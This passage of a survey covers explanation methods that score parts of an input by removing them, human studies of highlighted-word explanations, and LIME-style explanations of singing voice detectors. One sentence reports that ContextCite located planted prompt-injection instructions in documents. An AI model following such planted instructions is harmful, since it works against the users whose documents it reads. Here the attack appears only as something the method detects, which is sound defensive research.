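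In 2020 Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed filling the gaps with plausible words, a method they called input marginalization. A language model suggests replacements *w* for the missing word, and the explainer averages the classifier's output over them according to their probability:

$$p(y\mid x_{-t})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-t})\;p(y\mid x_{-t},w)$$

Here *x*<sub>−*t*</sub> is the text without word *t*. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a full average would take about 30,000 classifier calls for each word in the text. Kim and colleagues skipped unlikely replacements to make fewer calls, and reported that their scores were more faithful than those from simpler ways of removing words.

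Pham, Bui and colleagues disputed this in *Double Trouble* (2022). They argued that the original test favoured input marginalization because both the test and the method used BERT to fill the gaps. Using six measures and three data sets, they found no evidence that the method was better than leave-one-out. One reason is that a word BERT can easily guess gets a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. However, they found that natural replacements improved LIME on several measures, which makes sense because LIME removes many words at once, while leave-one-out removes only one.

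Using larger units reduces the problem with less computation. If an explainer deletes a whole sentence, the remaining sentences are still complete, although a word such as "she" or "this" may no longer have anything to refer to.

### From sentences down to words

For long prompts, sentences are therefore better units, because they are easier to read and need less computation. When the output is also text, the explainer needs a number that measures how much the answer changed. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, has two ways to calculate it. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen takes the average log probability of the original answer given the altered input. If the model returns only text, MExGen generates a new answer and measures how similar it is to the original.

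MExGen first splits the input into sentences and scores them. It then divides the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores the new units. One scoring method, C-LIME, uses a fixed number of copies per unit and removes only a few units at a time. With ten copies per unit, an article of 40 sentences and 800 words would take 400 calls to the model in the first round. If MExGen then split three sentences into five phrases each, the second round would have 52 units and take up to 520 calls. Scoring every word from the start would take 8,000 calls. Another method, L-SHAP, calculates Shapley-style scores using only each unit's near neighbours, so it can miss interactions between distant parts of the text.

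To test faithfulness, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and recorded how much the chosen measure fell. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Model and data set | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSUM news summaries | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| DistilBart, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
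| Flan-UL2, XSUM | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat Partition SHAP in every row of the table, but the gap was wide only for DistilBart, a summariser with 306 million parameters. The gap was about one point for Flan-UL2, the largest of the three models, with 20 billion parameters. All three models are old, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

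It is also unclear whether readers want the finer levels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between explanations that stopped at sentences and those that continued to smaller units.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually stop at sentences. They start from a statement in a model's answer and ask which sentences in the supplied documents led to it. ContextCite deletes a random half of the sentences, on average, and calculates the probability *p* that the model would still produce the same statement. It does this between 32 and 256 times and fits a linear surrogate to the results:

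$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-b-w\cdot v_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a list of ones and zeros marking which sentences are present, and the weights *w* are the attribution scores. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of calls low. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98.

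In tests with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested prompt injection, an attack that plants malicious instructions in documents. When the attack changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

A linear surrogate has no interaction terms, so the "not good" problem could return at the level of sentences, though it seems to be milder there. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests how well ContextCite's scores predict the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation was 0.97 on questions about a single Wikipedia article, 0.94 on news summaries and 0.87 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several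 documents. With the newer and larger Qwen3 32B, the correlations were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.77. The correlation was lowest on HotpotQA for both models, which is consistent with sentences interacting more when an answer has to combine them.

ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) addresses this with a separate surrogate and tests it on GPT-4o mini and two open models, treating all three as closed systems.

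### When the model already knows the answer

A sentence can get a low score because the model has the same information from another source. If two sentences give the same date, deleting either one barely changes the output, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. ContextCite works better here because some of the shortened prompts it tests lack both sentences. But deleting text from the prompt can't remove what the model learned in training, so a sentence that repeats something the model already learned can still get a low score.

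Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity documents, then showing them passages from those documents alongside new ones. Scores from ContextCite and two other removal methods shifted downwards after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed, with an overlap between old and new rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the methods to tell known passages from new ones, none did noticeably better than guessing.

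They call such scores unfaithful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue instead that an explanation should not credit the documents if the model answers from memory. This view is right under the definition of a removal-based score, because the model would have given the same answer without the sentence. But someone who discards low-scoring sentences as irrelevant may throw away the evidence needed to check the answer.

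Trinh and colleagues also show that common faithfulness tests favour methods that resemble the tests. One test measures the drop after deleting the top sentence, which is almost the same as leave-one-out. Another measures how well a method predicts the effect of random deletions, which ContextCite's surrogate is trained to do. They also tried checking whether the model answers correctly with only the top-ranked passages and whether it fails without them. TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, did best in seven of nine comparisons on this test, although it had done worse than ContextCite at predicting the effect of random deletions.

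### Cheaper scores for long histories

Computing time becomes a pressing concern again with agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps and build up long histories of messages and tool results. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an agent's output back through several earlier steps, so it needs scores at each one. Each round of scoring takes 64 passes over the conversation with ContextCite, compared with one for a method based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens.

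Scoring text by attention takes little compute, but its accuracy varies between models. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletions during a training phase to learn how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism, so that later explanations don't need deletions.

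*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) runs small open models on the agent's recorded history and uses their gradients to rank the earlier steps, without querying the agent's own model. Each ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A system built on several such rankings identified the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model given the same task. The method is fast and works on closed models, but its scores come from a different model than the one that acted, and it does not delete the source to test whether the agent would have acted differently.

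## Text: what readers make of highlighted words

A reader who sees "never" highlighted in dark green should conclude that the model relied heavily on that word. Ideally, they could also guess what the model would do with a similar sentence. They may fail because the scores contain too little information, the colours mislead them, or single words are the wrong units. Most experiments vary only one of these, so how to interpret a disappointing result depends on whether the experiment tested the scores, the display or the units.

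### Recognising the class

Readers do well when they only have to guess a text's class from a few of its words. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people the three highest-ranked fragments of a text, without the text itself, and asked them to guess its class. Across this and two other tasks, 367 crowdworkers judged Amazon reviews and 121 people with university training judged abstracts of scientific papers. Guesses that matched the model's prediction earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and guesses that didn't match lost the same amounts. LIME's words averaged about 0.7 on both data sets, while random words averaged less than 0.1. LIME still averaged 0.64 on texts that the model had misclassified, so people were recognising the model's answer and not just the correct one.

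The explanations did poorly on the other two tasks, which also mainly test the scores. In one, people compared highlights from a good model and a poorly trained one and picked the more reasonable model. On the Amazon reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. In the other, people saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and guessed the true class. LIME averaged about zero overall, and −0.45 on the reviews that the model had misclassified. The words LIME highlighted showed what the model had predicted but gave people little help in judging whether the prediction was a good one.

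### Predicting the model's output

People can easily guess a class from the evidence for it, partly because the evidence reveals the answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem with two tests of simulatability. The tests used one neural network that classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative, and another that predicted from tabular records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

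In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the output for an altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction. Both tests measured how much participants' accuracy changed between the two rounds. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that participants could not succeed by giving the true label.

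The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation. Before seeing explanations, they predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for text and 70.7% for tabular data. The table combines both tests and gives the change in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval:

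| Method | Text: responses | Text: change | Tabular: responses | Tabular: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 190 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 179 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 181 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 215 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | 223 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 192 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | 230 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 182 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | 320 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 254 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The prototype method is a form of explanation by example. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips.

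LIME's gain on tabular data is the only one whose interval excludes zero. This fits poorly with the view that tables are the hard case, but Sokol and Flach's objections concern how LIME builds its units from a table, a step the reader never sees. Readers may find tables easier because every record has the same columns, so what they learn about age or occupation applies to the next person, whereas the important words in one review may not appear in the next.

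However, the evidence that LIME helped more with tabular data than with text is weak. Its gain was 10.3 points larger on tabular data, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the two estimates are independent. And even if none of the ten combinations in the table had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one would look as convincing as LIME's tabular result. The safest reading is that LIME probably helped with tabular data, and that any benefit for text was too small for this study to detect.

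One of the text examples shows how LIME can fail. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME's five words for the original included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. These weights gave readers no reason to expect that changing the three words would flip the prediction. However, no real reviewer would write the altered version, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their altered texts are often unnatural.

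Participants saw LIME's five words as a list with weights, so the experiment tested the scores and not the highlighting. They rated LIME 4.78 out of 7 for text, the highest of the five methods, but it barely changed their accuracy. Higher ratings also didn't make correct predictions noticeably more likely. LIME's popularity in the comparison of tweets is therefore poor evidence that people understood its explanations.

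### Editing a text to change the output

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering the explanations when they had to make predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) made this easier by giving people one test after every two training examples, and they also let people experiment with the model. Each of 173 crowdworkers saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews of hotels, which a model classed as genuine or fake. For each review, they guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing the review's opinion. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Most groups also saw highlighted words that updated with their edits, but only during training.

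The groups had about 25 people each. For a BERT classifier, their edits at test had these effects:

| What people saw in training | Average drop in confidence at test (points) | Predictions flipped at test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear model that imitates BERT | 14.9 | 21.3% |
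| The same highlights plus 40 cue words | 23.6 | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients scores words by adding up the model's gradients between a reference input and the actual text. Only the group in the last row differs significantly from the group without explanations, by 14.3 points of confidence (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). People in the last-row group saw the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class alongside every training review.

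People who saw LIME's highlights paid attention to them. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time. But editing these words reduced the model's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear model. This suggests that, at least for this task, the problem was with LIME's scores rather than how people read them.

The cue words may have worked because, like the columns of a table, the list stayed the same from one review to the next, so people could learn it and use it later. About a fifth of their edits during the test involved a cue word. LIME explains one text at a time, so readers have to work out for themselves which words matter in general.

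Even exact scores did not let people predict the model. A separate group saw highlights for a logistic regression, a linear model whose coefficients fully describe how it works. They guessed its answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without highlights. During training, their edits lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 for the control group. At test, the advantage shrank to about 3 points, and the interval just included zero. No explanation in the study clearly improved people's guesses.

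### Words that need their own explanation

A highlight marks a word without explaining why it matters, so even a correct score can leave people puzzled. In the hotel reviews, "Chicago" is strong evidence that a review is fake, although all the hotels are in Chicago. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trace this to fake reviews that repeat a hotel's full name, including the city. They gave language models 30 predictive words and asked what patterns of writing might explain why they were predictive. In a test with people, the resulting descriptions improved understanding of the cues.

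The descriptions leave out much of the information the classifier uses, though. Qu and colleagues had four language models use them to detect fake reviews. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved from 0.59 to 0.66 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The simple word-based classifier scored 0.88. Qu and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses about the reviews, not as faithful accounts of the classifier.

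Faithfulness is a bigger concern when the prose starts from what readers expect. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then used their answers to prompt a language model to explain a classifier's decisions. Another 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words and rated the prose higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. But the study tested how people rated the display, and an explanation based on people's own reasons could persuade them even if the classifier had used different ones.

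### Misreading the colours

Even when the scores are right and the words make sense, people may misjudge how dark a highlight is or let something other than the colour affect how important they think a word was. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested the display by itself. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words in shades of red and asked them to rate how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the 7,500 ratings that the shades didn't explain had to come from the readers or the text.

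Schuff and colleagues separated the influences with a regression that, leaving out its interaction terms, has roughly this form:

$$r^*=f_1(\text{shade})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+u_{\text{person}}+u_{\text{sentence}}$$

Here *r*\* is perceived importance on a continuous scale, which the regression divides into the seven possible answers. Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data, and the *u* terms account for people who generally give high ratings and for unusual sentences. If word length made no difference, *f*<sub>2</sub> would be flat.

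Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the highlights as intended. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. A short word such as "not" may therefore look less important than its score warrants. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and a word got a lower rating if others in its sentence were darker. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

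Readers gave emotional words higher ratings regardless of how they were shaded, which suggests that they confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. This bias is unfortunate because highlights are most useful when a model relies on words that a person would ignore.

A second study, which used a supposed fact-checking model, collected 3,750 ratings from 25 German speakers. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and drift, but not the effect of a word's rank within its sentence. Capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role also affected these ratings.

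The third study compared ordinary colours, corrected colours and bar charts, using scores from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, with 50 sentences for each display. To correct the colours, Schuff and colleagues used the regression from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words. The bar charts gave every word a bar on the same fixed scale.

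Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Corrected colours removed the drift over time, but replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. Neither display fixed most of the other biases. Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale of the bars to stop people judging words relative to their neighbours, but it didn't. Bars are still a better choice when word lengths vary a lot, though they separate the scores from the sentence and take up more space.

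### The influence of neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, much the same team (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences, which contain many fixed phrases such as "New York". This tests both the display and whether words are suitable units. With random shades and 64 participants, the shade of the word to the left could raise or lower a word's rating. A darker "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important when the two formed a phrase, but a darker unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important, as a grey square looks lighter beside a black one.

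When 36 other people saw real SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a clear effect, raising or lowering the word's rating depending on the word's own shade. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differed because SHAP scores of nearby words are related, whereas random scores are not. The smaller sample may also have hidden some effects. Neighbours affected ratings in both experiments, but in different ways, so a designer could not reliably correct for the effect by adjusting the colours.

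Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should show scores for single words. Giving a phrase one colour would at least stop its words from influencing each other, but they did not test this.

### Phrases and user-chosen segments

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared words with phrases of two to four words. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a network's output back through its layers, phrases raised the score for guessing the class from 0.13 to 0.26 on Amazon reviews and from 0.26 to 0.44 on scientific abstracts. On the abstracts, however, the score rose even more when the highlights were random, from 0.07 for words to 0.29 for phrases. Some of the benefit must therefore come from showing people more of the text, which weakens the evidence for larger units. Participants also marked down some fragments because the highlighting looked odd, so a phrase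 should follow the grammar of the sentence.

With *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) let users divide a prompt into segments themselves. The tool scores the segments with KernelSHAP by removing segments and sampling ten new answers each time. In one example, a language model advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right part of the text. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores showed that the model had used the decisive detail, and a faithfulness measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

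Ten people used the tool to explain answers to questions and other tasks. Four experts then compared ten of these explanations with automatic ones and found those with human-made segments most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% for MExGen and 8% for Partition SHAP. The human-made segments did best on questions that require several facts, where meaningful phrases may be hardest to find automatically.

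This is the clearest result in favour of better units, but it comes from four judges and at most 40 comparisons, and it measures preference. Users who already have a theory about the answer may also choose segments that seem to confirm it. Boyle and colleagues try to prevent this by showing the result of a faithfulness test alongside the scores. The larger survey by Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference for units smaller than sentences.

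### Highlights in a language model's answers

Highlights can also appear in the answer itself, to help a reader check it. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which a language model had marked the facts it took from the question. The model added these highlights itself, so the experiment tests the display but does not evaluate removal-based scores. People had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They took 47 seconds on average with highlights and 62 without. Highlights also raised the share of correct answers they recognised from 78.8% to 84.5%. But their accuracy on incorrect answers fell to 54.8%, because highlights made people more inclined to believe an answer whether or not it was correct.

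*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) scores parts of a coding request by their influence on the model's output. Participants mostly found the scores useful, but one programmer raised a related worry about accepting code that handled the highlighted parts well and overlooked the rest.

Other kinds of explanation, not just highlights, can give readers false confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

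## Audio: blocks of time and frequency in singing voice detection

A song has no breaks like the spaces between words in a text, and the voice, drums and guitar often sound at the same time. SoundLIME, which Mishra and colleagues published in 2017, divides a recording by time and frequency, regardless of its content. They tested it on singing voice detection, in which a model decides whether a short clip of music contains singing. In a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Mishra explains that they chose this task because people know roughly what distinguishes a voice from an instrument, so they can listen to an explanation and judge whether it makes sense. The task is still hard for a model, because violins and electric guitars can resemble a voice.

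### Three ways to divide a sound

SoundLIME has three kinds of unit. Temporal units are slices of time that include every frequency. Spectral units are parts of the frequency range that last for the whole clip. The 2017 paper used single frequencies for these, but the thesis groups them into wider bands. Time-frequency units are rectangular blocks of a spectrogram, each covering a short time and a limited range of frequencies.

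The rest of the method is ordinary LIME. If a clip has four slices, the list (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps the first and third and fills the second and fourth with zeros. SoundLIME runs the detector on many such copies and fits a weighted linear surrogate, which gives each slice a score. To keep the explanation short, SoundLIME reports only three units. It picks them by forward selection, adding at each step the unit that most improves the fit.

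### A detector with the wrong reasons

Mishra and colleagues first explained two detectors that work from MFCC summaries, a decision tree and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). On the test songs, the tree was right 71.4% of the time and the forest 76.3%. Always answering "vocal" would have scored 57.5%, so both detectors had learned something useful, though not necessarily what singing sounds like.

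The researchers cut one-second clips into ten slices of 100 milliseconds, numbered 0 to 9, and made 1,000 copies of each clip. They also changed how the detectors computed a spectrum. Software usually fades the edges of each stretch of sound first, but a slice in a faded part would have almost no energy and so little chance of a high score. Mishra therefore left out the fade. These are the results for four clips from one song, all of which both detectors correctly called vocal:

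| Clip | Slices with singing | Tree's confidence | Tree's top slices | Forest's top slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 to 9 | 97% | 6, 7, 9 | 2, 0, 7 |
| 178 | 0 to 9 | 86% | 9, 8, 4 | 9, 6, 0 |
| 58 | 0 to 3 | 80% | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 124 | 6 to 9 | 92% | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

The first two clips contain singing throughout, so any slice would seem a plausible reason for the tree's prediction. But when the researchers listened to the tree's top slices, they noticed that most also contained the strong onset of an instrumental note. They suspected that the tree was responding to these onsets, so they looked for clips in which the singing and the purely instrumental music came at different times.

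In clip 58 the voice stops after slice 3, yet the tree's two strongest slices were 6 and 5. In clip 124 the voice starts at slice 6, and the tree's two strongest slices were 0 and 4. In each clip, only one of the tree's top three slices contained singing, about what random picks would give. For the forest, two of the top three slices contained singing in one clip and all three did in the other.

Mishra and colleagues concluded that the tree had not learned to recognise singing in general, although its accuracy looked respectable. Two clips from one song are weak evidence for that conclusion. The idea about onsets is also a guess, because nobody added or removed an onset to see whether the tree's prediction changed.

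In *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues used SoundLIME on a network that distinguishes live speech from replayed recordings. The scores for frequency bands were nearly equal and revealed little. The scores for slices of time showed that when the network classified a recording as a replay, it relied almost entirely on the first or last 400 milliseconds, apparently because of a quirk in the data set. When the researchers altered those parts of the recordings, the network's error rate changed in the direction they had predicted. Even coarse slices can therefore expose a real fault, if someone checks the explanation by experiment.

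### From slices to blocks

Mishra and colleagues describe two limits of time slices. Slices need to last at least about 100 milliseconds for people to hear them clearly, which rules out very fine divisions. And when someone sings over a band, as in clips 41 and 178, a high-scoring slice shows when the important sound occurred but not which sound it was.

Time-frequency blocks partly solve the second problem. The researchers tried them on a convolutional network that takes 1.6 seconds of music as a spectrogram. They divided the time axis into six parts and the frequency axis into four, giving 24 blocks, and made 2,000 perturbed copies. In one example, a singer performs with accompaniment for 0.9 seconds, then the accompaniment continues alone. They turned the three highest-scoring blocks back into sound and heard singing in all of them. The blocks that counted against "vocal" all came from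 the instrumental part.

They also compared SoundLIME with saliency maps of the same spectrograms. Over 1,349 excerpts, SoundLIME's top three blocks contained 46.5% of the most salient points on average, though three blocks cover only 12.5% of the spectrogram. For individual excerpts, the overlap ranged from under 10% to 100%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the low values may come from excerpts where the network is too non-linear for a linear surrogate to approximate. Neither method was known to be right, so their agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

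Rectangular blocks of time and frequency can't separate a singer from a guitar when both occupy the same frequencies at the same time. An explanation can instead separate the recording into instruments and use each one as a unit.

### How many copies it takes

Because SoundLIME picks its copies at random, two runs on the same clip can select different units. More copies make the result more stable but take longer. In the 2017 tests, an explanation with 10,000 copies took about five minutes on a laptop, and the researchers settled on 1,000 as a compromise.

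Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) needed more copies than that in later experiments, reported in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*. They retrained the convolutional network, explained each of 400 excerpts five times using ten slices of time, and counted how many different slices appeared in the top three across the five explanations. Perfect agreement would give a count of three. The median count fell to four only with about 50,000 copies, and 500 excerpts from a second music collection gave a similar result.

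Much of this computation is avoidable. Ten slices have only 1,024 possible combinations, so 50,000 random copies include each one almost 50 times on average. If the filler is fixed, the network gives the same output each time a combination repeats. An analyst could instead run each combination once and weight it by how often random sampling would draw it. This would remove the randomness and take about a fiftieth of the computation. With 24 blocks there are nearly 17 million combinations, so the analyst has to sample.

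### What to put in the gaps

Stable scores can still be wrong if the filler affects the detector. The meaning of a zero depends on where the software inserts it. In a waveform, zeros are silence. The network in the 2020 experiments takes a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, adjusted so that each frequency band averages zero over the training songs. A zero in this spectrogram therefore means about the usual loudness for that band, and inserting it can make a quiet passage louder.

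In 2020, Mishra and colleagues compared zero with four other fillers: the lowest value in the whole data set, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and random noise. They used 70,000 copies to limit the effects of sampling. For one excerpt without singing, the top three slices were 4, 3 and 6 with zero; 6, 9 and 1 with the excerpt's average; and 1, 0 and 9 with noise. In seven of the eight excerpts they examined closely, no slice or frequency band appeared in the top three for all five fillers. Some of the disagreement came from the data set's lowest value, which gave unstable results even with that many copies.

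On 1,800 further excerpts, filling with zero and filling with the excerpt's average gave the most similar explanations, which makes sense because both fillers are a kind of average. Filling with noise often gave a top three that shared no blocks with the top three from filling with zero.

To find out which filler was best, the researchers built excerpts with a known answer. They took songs whose vocals and instruments were available as separate recordings, cut instrumental passages into ten slices and replaced three with the vocals alone. They kept the 656 excerpts that the network correctly called vocal and checked whether SoundLIME found the three vocal slices:

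| Filler | All three slices found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt's average | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Excerpt's lowest value | 7% | 63% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 1% | 18% |

Every filler did far better than guessing, and the excerpt's average was the best at finding all three. The artificial excerpts may partly explain the low numbers in the first column. The network was trained on songs in which voice and instruments overlap, so it may have handled abrupt switches to solo vocals badly. It may also have relied on only two of the three slices, in which case an explanation that left out the third would be faithful but count as a miss.

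Mishra and colleagues propose using tests like this to choose a filler for any detector. But in such a test, an explanation counts as correct when it points to the singing. An analyst who used one on the decision tree would choose whichever filler made the tree look most sensible, and this could hide the fault that SoundLIME had exposed.

### Planting a cause

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, used adversarial examples to avoid assuming that the detector relies on singing. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. Because the original and altered clips get different labels, the alteration must have caused the switch.

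Praher and colleagues studied another convolutional network that detects singing voice. They divided its input spectrogram into 20 blocks, five along time and four along frequency, and ran LIME with 8,192 perturbed copies, replacing the removed blocks with an average value. From each of 16 songs, they took ten altered clips that had originally counted as singing and ten that had not.

An alteration usually spreads over many blocks, and the largest change isn't necessarily the one that matters. The researchers therefore tested the explanations by experiment. They took the original clip, inserted the alteration only in LIME's top three blocks, and ran the detector again. If those blocks explained the wrong answer, it should have come back. They altered either the sound itself or the spectrogram:

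| Change of label | Altered sound | Altered spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| "No singing" to "singing" | 53% | 41% |
| "Singing" to "no singing" | 21% | 32% |

The top three blocks reproduced the wrong label in 21% to 53% of cases. Choosing the blocks with the largest alterations worked better for nearly every number of blocks, so LIME's selection was not the best available. But an ordinary user could not choose blocks this way, because it requires knowing the alteration in advance.

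An alteration spread over the whole spectrogram might be an unfair target for LIME, so the researchers also selected clips in which changing a single block was enough to switch the label. Overall, LIME ranked that block first in fewer than half of these clips. This is better than the 5% expected from guessing, but it would be a poor result for someone trying to find a fault.

LIME did much better when the cause was obvious. The researchers drew large symbols on spectrograms of instrumental clips until the detector labelled them "singing", and in their examples LIME identified the drawings. Its linear surrogates also fitted well, but a good fit did not reliably indicate a correct explanation. In the single-block test, the fit scores for right and wrong explanations overlapped heavily.

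Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME can't reliably find the most relevant regions unless they are rather obvious. Another reason for the poor results is that LIME and the test make different comparisons. LIME compares an altered block with the average filler, so its score covers both the original music in the block and the alteration, while the test compares the altered block with the original one. Suppose that several blocks of a guitar solo already bring a clip close to "singing", and a small alteration elsewhere changes the label to "singing". LIME could correctly give the guitar blocks higher scores, although only the altered block explains why the label changed. A filler taken from the original clip would make the two comparisons match, but in practice nobody has an unaltered version.

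The researchers also found that LIME's code weights the copies by comparing their lists of ones and zeros rather than the sounds themselves. Removing a silent block therefore counts as much as removing the loudest one.

### What the filler adds

All these tests measure one output, such as the probability of singing. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examined how a filler changes all of a model's outputs at once. It used three classifiers that each recognise 527 kinds of sound. One was an Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), and the other two were versions of a convolutional network called PANNs, one trained with SpecAugment and one without. SpecAugment blanks out strips of time and frequency during training, so a model trained with it has already processed inputs with gaps.

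The researchers first filled 1,100 clips completely, so that no original sound remained. A neutral filler would leave a model with no opinion, but each filler led to a recognisable answer. The table shows the most common top label and the model's average confidence in it:

| Filler | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence, 61% | Silence, 33% | Music, 19% |
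| Average | Mains hum, 69% | Buzzer, 22% | Sine wave, 51% |
| Noise | White noise, 47% | White noise, 34% | Static, 23% |

Zero means silence here because the researchers inserted it before taking the logarithm. The average filler holds each frequency at its average level for the clip, which produces a steady sound that models tend to label as a hum or tone. The excerpt's average did best in the 2020 singing test, but a similar filler is far from neutral for these classifiers.

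They then filled only part of each clip, using 9,600 different masks per clip. They converted each of the 527 probabilities *q* to a logit, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The 527 logits locate an output as a point in a space with 527 dimensions. The analysis draws a straight line from the output for the fully filled clip to the output for the original, and measures how far the output for a partly filled clip lies along that line and how far to the side of it:

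$$\mathbf d=\mathbf v_{\text{original}}-\mathbf v_{\text{filled}},\qquad \Delta\mathbf v=\mathbf v_{\text{partial}}-\mathbf v_{\text{filled}}$$

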